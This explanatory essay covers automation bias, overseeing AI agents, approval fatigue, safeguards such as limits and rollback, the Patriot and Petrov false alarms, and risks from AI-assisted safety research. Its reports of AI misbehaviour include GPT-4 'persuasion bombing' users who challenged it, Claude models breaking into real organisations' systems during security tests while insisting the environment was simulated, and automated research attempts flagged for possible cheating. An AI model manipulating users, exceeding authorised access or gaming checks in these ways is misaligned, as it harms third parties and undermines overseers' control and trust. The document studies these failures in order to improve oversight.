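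The aid therefore reduced the number of errors but concentrated them on the 12 events where it had failed. Students who used it made about 11 errors each, more than half of them on those events. If those events were the dangerous ones, the cockpit could be less safe even though the average score improved. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%, but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

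Experience doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias*, a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but making pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect. Pilots also tended to remember confirming signals that had never appeared.

Trials with language models have found similar effects. In 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. As NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports, the doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o. Some received correct suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the doctors consulted the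 model, and those given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work.

People can also trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 members of the public to identify a military target, then gave them advice and let them reconsider. The cadets were better at judging when to trust an algorithm. The paper suggests that military education and experience with AI may explain this, but it could not prove it. It also cites the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, and the crew overrode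 it. The aim of training is therefore to help people tell when the machine is wrong, since more suspicion alone would also make them reject good advice.

### Can people check an AI agent's work?

An agent's work can be harder to check than a single piece of advice because the reviewer didn't see how the agent produced it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the automatic tests didn't detect. The participants knew these tests covered only basic functions.

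People fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily caught defects that made a test fail. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. These numbers are small, and across all tasks, a previous visible failure made no difference to the catch rate.

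People who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. The gap shows that proper oversight can use up much of the time an agent saves, but it doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors, because some of the extra time went on the repair itself. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17%.

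A clearer record of an agent's steps may not be enough for people to catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that tested ways to display the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent's log listed three items as added to a takeaway order, and the user believed it, but the basket held only two. The researchers' improved display helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident than with the old display.

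### What happens when people challenge the model?

A reviewer who suspects an error may ask the model to justify its answer. Researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick studied what happened when staff at Boston Consulting Group did this, as Axios reported in May 2026 in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that 72 of the 244 consultants in the study tried to check the model's work.

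Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports that the consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of arguments, including claims about its own credibility. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

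Some of the recommendations the consultants challenged may have been correct, and a model should defend a correct answer. Walsh also doesn't report how often the arguments changed a consultant's mind, and GPT-4 is several generations old. But the study is consistent with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are biased towards their own answers. Other models give in too easily when a user disagrees. Whether a model defends or drops an answer is therefore poor evidence of whether the answer was correct, and reviewers should check important claims outside the conversation.

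### Why approval prompts stop working

Many agents ask for permission before taking a risky step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

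Permission prompts work only if people read them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that weak user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, an agent may ask to run "setup.py" without showing what the script does.

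*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a reviewer who tires to argue that asking a human to approve actions more often can make a system less safe. Suppose an AI agent attempts six dangerous actions a day. If it sends the 50 riskiest-looking actions to a reviewer, and five of them are dangerous, a careful reviewer can stop all five. If it sends 500, including all six dangerous ones, a tired reviewer who properly reads one in ten will stop fewer than one dangerous action a day on average.

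### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence units shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people in total. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shooting. The Tornado began its descent on a path that matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because they covered missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power,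 that the aircrew didn't know about.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they did. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A US investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

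A minute is long enough to cancel a launch, but this crew had little information to check the software against. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Without this information, more time might not have improved their judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that studies disagree on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse.

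*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study, reports that earlier tests had shown that the Patriot missile system could misclassify aircraft, but crew training never covered this. The Army's inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended that crews operate Patriot manually.

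The shootings also show that when real threats are rare, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles during the 30-day campaign. US Patriot units wrongly targeted two allied aircraft, or about one in every 20,000 flights, but those two made up 18% of the 11 targets the units engaged.

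### Does abstention catch confident errors?

Software can limit how many errors reach people. A system can, for example, act only when its confidence is above a threshold, and leave the remaining cases unanswered or pass them to a person. The table applies this method to the 100 invented answers used earlier to explain calibration, whose averages match those that Michael and colleagues found.

| Lowest confidence at which the system answers | Answers given | Wrong answers given | Errors avoided | Right answers withheld |
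|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 90 | 18 | 3 | 7 |
| 90% | 70 | 11 | 10 | 20 |
| 100% | 30 | 3 | 18 | 52 |

At a threshold of 90%, the system withholds two right answers for every error it avoids. This may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for film recommendations. Whether it is worthwhile also depends on who handles the 30 unanswered cases. A system that makes 20,000 decisions an hour and passes on 30% of them sends reviewers 6,000 cases an hour. If each case takes one minute, the organisation needs 100 reviewers.

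Abstaining when confidence is low does not stop errors that a system makes with high confidence. No confidence threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives both the same confidence. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 95% confidence, but only 800 are right. A 90% threshold lets through all 200 wrong answers, and a 96% threshold blocks them along with the 800 right ones.

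Developers can correct some overconfidence by checking the model's past answers. If answers given with 95% confidence were right only 80% of the time, the software can treat 95% as 80%. A rule that stops answers below 90% confidence would then stop all of these answers, including the correct ones, because the correction doesn't help the system tell which are wrong. The correction may also fail on unfamiliar cases, where past accuracy is a poor guide.

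### Limits and pauses

Rate and size limits restrict how much a system can do before somebody notices a fault, so they work even when its confidence is misleading. If an agent that pays invoices can make at most ten payments a minute, of up to $500 each, and a supervisor takes 15 minutes to notice a fault, the agent can lose no more than $75,000. Software outside the agent must enforce these limits, and Knight Capital had no such software.

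A rate limit doesn't prevent a single disastrous action, such as the command that deleted PocketOS's database. It can also fail if many agents share a fault and each has its own limit. A hundred of these payment agents could lose $7.5 million in the same 15 minutes, so an organisation also needs a limit on their combined payments. Limits can also delay legitimate work, for example when a company must make thousands of urgent refunds in one day.

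An automatic pause stops a system when a measurement crosses a set level. For most of the trading day, US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close. Software can trigger the halt instantly, and people then have time to work out what is happening. The five-second pause in May 2010 suggests that even a short halt can help.

A pause needs a trigger that responds to the right signal. A fault that affected only one small company's shares wouldn't trigger a market-wide limit. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it begins, which can speed up the fall in prices.

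Some processes cannot be stopped safely. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but noted that an aircraft in flight must be stabilised instead. Similarly, stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than letting it finish. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the system should do when it stops.

### Staged release and undo

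In a staged release, developers give a new version to a small share of users and watch for problems before releasing it more widely. If a faulty update would affect 100,000 cases a day, limiting it to 1% of them reduces that number to 1,000.

A small trial can easily miss a rare fault. If an update fails in one case in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of including no failures (0.999<sup>1000</sup>). With 3,000 cases, the chance falls to 5%, but the trial takes three days instead of one. Developers also have to recognise the failure when it occurs, which is difficult if it looks like a normal answer.

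A staged release also tests only what happens during the trial. Knight installed its new code in stages, but this did not protect it because the new orders began on every server on the same morning.

Delays and undo options give people time to correct an error after the system has made its decision. During a delay, anyone who spots an error can cancel the action before it takes effect. An undo option lets the action take effect at once but keeps what is needed to reverse it. Railway, for example, keeps deleted data recoverable for 48 hours. Undo is usually more convenient because correct actions don't have to wait.

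Both methods work only if somebody notices the error before the time runs out. If an agent corrupts a few records that nobody opens for a month, a 48-hour window won't help. Other people may also act on the result in the meantime, as when a customer travels to collect a car the system has wrongly confirmed. Some effects can't be reversed. If a company deletes a leaked document from its website, people who have already copied it still have their copies.

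### What makes an automatic check independent?

A second system can check the first much faster than a person could. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this kind of check in a randomised trial with 72 doctors. The doctors assessed six patient cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three models from different families.

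Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two signals together, so we can't tell how much the light contributed. The trial probably also favored the method, because the researchers added the errors on purpose, and other models are more likely to share a model's natural mistakes.

The best checks use different information or methods from the system they check, as Lean does when it verifies a model's proof.

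Patriot's electronic query was a separate source of evidence, but it could only confirm that an aircraft was friendly. A missing reply could mean an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The software used the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, much as Robodebt treated a person's failure to reply as evidence that they owed a debt. An independent check needs a way to report "no information", and the system must not treat that as agreement.

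The person using the check also affects how well it works. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), one of several studies to describe a way to reduce over-reliance, notes that people rely less on a machine's wrong advice if they must decide for themselves before they see it. This takes more time, so it suits a small number of important decisions better than a stream of routine ones.

### When speed prevents harm

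A fast automatic system can also correct errors that people would be too slow to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a child steps into the road 25 metres ahead. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers about 21 metres before braking and hits the child at about 40 km/h. An automatic system that reacts in 0.3 seconds, with the same brakes, stops the car after about 16 metres. If the system had to wait for a person to approve braking, the car would hit the child.

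Patriot's record in 2003 is evidence of the same benefit. Its units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The board noted that the missiles were fairly slow, so they were arguably not a severe test.

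Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give the flight times of Iraqi missiles as three to seven minutes. By their estimate, failing to fire at a real missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a missed missile would kill 1,000 people and a wrong shot would kill two, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds about 0.2%. This argument is much weaker for the Tornado, because an anti-radiation missile mainly threatens the radar and its crew, so waiting would have put far fewer people at risk.

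Fast correction helps with ordinary software too. Suppose a bad update causes 2,000 wrong decisions an hour. If a person takes 30 minutes to notice and restore the previous version, the system makes 1,000 wrong decisions. A program that monitors complaints or failed tests and restores the old version within a minute would limit the total to about 33. But automatic rollback needs a previous version that still works, which Knight didn't have.

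Automatic systems are safest when a mistaken intervention does little harm. Needless braking may only jolt the passengers, although a car behind could hit them, and a needless trading halt delays some sales. A needless missile launch can kill an allied crew, and nobody can undo that. The Defense Science Board therefore recommended giving Patriot's operators more control, while accepting that heavy missile attacks would require automation. Bainbridge thought that failures lasting only seconds needed a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If designers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process.

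## Could fast mistakes lead to a catastrophe?

The mistakes described so far caused financial losses, data loss and some deaths, but none threatened a whole society. A catastrophe would kill a very large number of people or do damage that a society could not repair. Researchers disagree about whether fast mistakes could cause one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect most accidents to stay local, because companies and regulators have reasons to limit the damage. Paul Scharre worries that automated weapons on both sides of a war could escalate it before anyone intervened. Other people think the main danger is a capable system with the wrong aims, which would make blunders a distraction. One of them, Lifland (2026), doubts in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how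 to give a superintelligent system the right aims.

### Do accidents stay local?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations try a system on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something dangerous.

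Narayanan and Kapoor also expect careless companies to lose business. Waymo, a cautious developer of self-driving cars, pulled ahead of its rivals, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Where companies can push the cost of accidents onto other people, as American meatpackers and steamboat operators once did, regulation can make them pay. They admit that this has worked badly for social media, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product.

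Knight Capital lost its own money, so it fits their account well, but Robodebt does not, because the government was collecting money from its own errors. Trials on minor tasks can also miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions. Knight's broken code, for example, did no harm for seven years because nobody had switched it on.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list exceptions to their argument. If one company's AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its misbehaviour could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study, so their argument can't be used to rebut Scharre's.

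Kapoor and Narayanan revised parts of their position in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems during tests. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing. They still think events support their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that institutions are an important source of stability and need serious reform.

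A gradual start doesn't guarantee a mild outcome. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right about the labour market of 2035, but argues that this is the wrong question for a technology that could change human life more than any before it.

A record of contained accidents is not enough to rule out a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor would also need to show that the people who can stop a system are themselves harmed by its errors, and that errors are corrected before the damage becomes permanent. Both would have to hold even when thousands of organisations use the same faulty model at once.

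### Could a war escalate before anyone stopped it?

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, calls the danger a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he compares it to a flash crash in the stock market, where people can't intervene within milliseconds. Each side would automate its responses to keep up with the other, and the systems could then escalate the conflict in ways people struggled to control.

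A flash war could be harder to stop than a flash crash, even if the systems react no faster. In May 2010, a single exchange could halt E-Mini trading for all buyers and sellers, but no comparable authority can pause both sides of a war. If one country pauses its systems, the other may keep attacking, so neither has much reason to pause first.

Faster decisions matter most where the weapons are quick, as in cyberattacks or fighting at short range. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive however quickly a computer orders the launch. But a fast conflict could start a slower and worse one. For example, an automated cyberattack might accidentally spread to the computers that control nuclear weapons, and the other side might interpret this as preparation for a first strike.

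Some weapons can already fire without approval for each shot. *Army of None*, the Arms Control Association's review of Scharre's book of the same name, describes the US Navy's Aegis system. In its "auto-special" mode, Aegis can launch missiles at aircraft or missiles it has identified as hostile, and operators can abort a strike. A flash war requires a chain of automatic responses between countries' weapons, but Aegis defends ships, and a defensive weapon that fires by mistake doesn't automatically set off another country's weapons.

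*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that armed forces will probably never fight "at machine speed", and that predictions of such a war keep placing it ten years away. Over the past 50 years, military organisations have come to depend more on information systems, which has led to more coordination problems and more drawn-out wars. That record is a good reason to distrust predictions of rapid, fully automated war. It is weaker evidence about short episodes, because automated systems could still make a long, slow war much worse within a few minutes.

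Governments have made commitments about this risk. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on keeping nuclear weapons under human control, and a declaration on responsible military use of AI that sixty countries have endorsed. It also suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea.

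A promise of human control means that a person decides whether to launch, but that person also needs reliable information. An AI system that filters radar and satellite data could mistakenly give them a confident warning with only minutes left to act. The best-known false warning of this kind came from a much simpler computer.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. It rated the warning's reliability at the highest level.

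Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, for several reasons. A country starting a nuclear war would launch hundreds of missiles, not five, to destroy the other side's missiles before they could be used. The satellite system was fairly new, and Petrov didn't fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, though it could not have detected missiles that early in their flight. He later described the decision as partly a gut feeling and said he had never been sure.

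No missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

As with Patriot, the software's high rating was a poor guide because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000, never misses a real attack, and the chance of an attack on any night is one in 100,000. About 99% of its alarms would then be false. Petrov didn't work this out, but he made a similar judgement when he compared the warning of a five-missile attack with what he knew about how a war would start, and doubted it.

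Accounts differ on how close the world came to nuclear war. Popular accounts often credit Petrov with saving the world. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations replied that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to launch required confirmation from several sources, including ground radar. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. If he had reported the warning as real, his superiors might have waited for the radar, which would have shown no missiles.

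On the other hand, they would have had only minutes to decide, and at a tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. People under pressure also don't always follow rules that require confirmation. The false alarm seems to have removed one of several barriers to a nuclear launch, and we don't know how strong the others were.

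The case therefore supports only part of Scharre's argument. A warning system can be confidently wrong about whether an attack is under way, and a person with time to doubt it can help. But the alarm did not start a chain of automatic responses, because launching missiles in response to the satellite warning required human decisions. To show that a flash war is likely, not just possible, Scharre would need evidence that governments are removing people from decisions to escalate, and that the automated systems on each side would react to one another.

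Scharre asks what an AI system would have done in Petrov's place. A current language model would quite possibly give the right answer, because Petrov's story and reasoning appear many times in its training text. For the same reason, testing a model on this case would reveal little about how it would handle a false alarm nobody had written about.

### Was it a mistake or a wrong aim?

People who worry more about wrong aims than about mistakes have a good reason. Anyone who notices a mistake can start to correct it, whereas a capable system with a wrong aim might try to hide it. Better reasoning also tends to reduce mistakes, but it would make a system with a wrong aim more dangerous.

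It can be hard to tell which of the two caused a particular failure. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security exercises against fictional targets. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their environment was simulated.

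In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that reading in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which also disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also found the models reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Its first conclusion was a confident error, made partly because it wanted to publish quickly.

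The three incidents it studied in depth differed in an important way:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because the two shared a name and it could reach the company's systems, and it almost never questioned this.
- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. When it realised its mistake, it stopped.
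- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. It also responded to signs of the real internet by noting that its next step would work either way.

A simple way to tell a mistake from a wrong aim is to correct the false belief and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did something close to this by rerunning the models from points in the original records with altered evidence. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, as we would expect from a mistake. When it made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour changed little, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

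Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system when they saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the task. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but tended not to when doing so would have meant stopping. People reason this way too, for example when a driver who is late decides that a yellow light has only just changed.

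This failure falls between an honest mistake and a wrong aim. The model already had the relevant knowledge, so better knowledge would not have prevented it. But Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between copies or attempts to conceal what they had done. The internal research model decided to stop, but this is less reassuring because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

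Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic could not find a single cause in the models' training. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

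Speed played a smaller part than in the Knight or PocketOS cases. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person watching could have stopped it. Nobody noticed, and Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January, until August. One kind of automatic monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It relied on the model's written reasoning, including the claim that the environment was simulated, so it was not an independent check.

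Kapoor and Narayanan see the year's incidents mainly as security failures, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its own. Neither point settles whether future systems will have wrong aims. People who consider blunders a distraction would need evidence that capable systems form aims of their own, carry them from one task to another and resist correction. These incidents don't provide that evidence, and Hägele and colleagues predict instead that advanced systems will mostly fail inconsistently. But evidence from today's models can't rule out such aims in much more capable ones, and a system with no aim beyond its task could still do great harm through biased reasoning.

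### What if AI wrongly judges a new model to be safe?

AI companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. A mistake in this work could do unusual damage, because later models would inherit it. If a company wrongly concluded that a model was safe, it might use that model to develop and test its successor before anyone found the error.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute argue that mistakes could lead to a catastrophe even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to judge whether the next generation of AI is safe. Much of that research has no clear test of success. Nobody can safely give a dangerous model real power to see whether it misuses that power, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such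 as tests of honesty, and have to judge how much this evidence proves.

Training agents to satisfy human reviewers makes the problem worse, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

Even if a company reports every test result correctly, it can draw the wrong conclusion when it combines them. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, safe models always pass, and each of five tests misses an unsafe model 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model passes all five only 0.03% of the time, so a model that passes has about one chance in 28,000 of being unsafe. If there is also a 5% chance that all five tests share a flaw that lets any unsafe model through, the chance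 that a passing model is unsafe rises to about one in 180. A company that overlooked the shared flaw would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 150.

Other sciences correct such errors when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in this case, the first sign of the error might be a dangerous model already in use.

Their paper is an argument about future research, but there is some evidence about how current agents perform. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the unpublished papers' human authors graded the results and firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. Among other faults, the agents presented negative results from very small experiments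 as real findings.

AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were working, and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continuing. The authors knew that AI had written the papers, which may have affected the grades they gave. Companies have also since released stronger models than the ones tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the failure is relevant to safety research, where an experiment too small to detect a problem could easily be mistaken for evidence that there isn't one.

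Results are better when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought it close to the finished model's score on a test of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Each training method took about 30 minutes on one chip, so an agent could try hundreds of ideas. A monitor flagged possible cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the confirmed cases were among the reported methods.

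Speed creates its own risk because an agent that tries hundreds of methods is likely to find some that pass an imperfect test by luck. A fresh test would expose most of these, but someone has to run it before others build on the results. The paper also warns that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

### Would a waiting period help?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced an experiment. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it for research to make future models more capable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes as an initial legal requirement for significantly more powerful models.

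Amodei presents the wait as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. It could also give people time to recheck safety findings. Suppose an independent team needs 60 days to discover that a new model's safety tests were flawed. Without a wait, the model could contribute to its successor for all 60 days. A 14-day wait would reduce that to 46 days, and a 60-day wait would let the team finish before the model contributed at all. The rule covers only capabilities research, so Anthropic's safety researchers could use the new model during the wait.

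The general case for delay is that safety work needs time to catch up. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should slow improvements in capability for this reason. Nolan reports that Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

The main disadvantage of delay is falling behind competitors. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. He also believes that Anthropic has more influence on other companies'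 safety practices when it leads. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

Critics mostly object that the wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if we are six model generations away from losing control, waiting 14 days for each would gain only 84 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its competitors do.

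Lifland is more positive and estimates the effect with a forecasting model. If Anthropic's 14-day wait continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone it by about two months. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a delay can be expensive for a company and give everyone else little extra time.

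Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, so for him none of these waits is nearly long enough, and a longer one would probably need an agreement with China. A few weeks could be enough to catch a flawed safety test, provided someone outside the original team spends them looking for the flaw.
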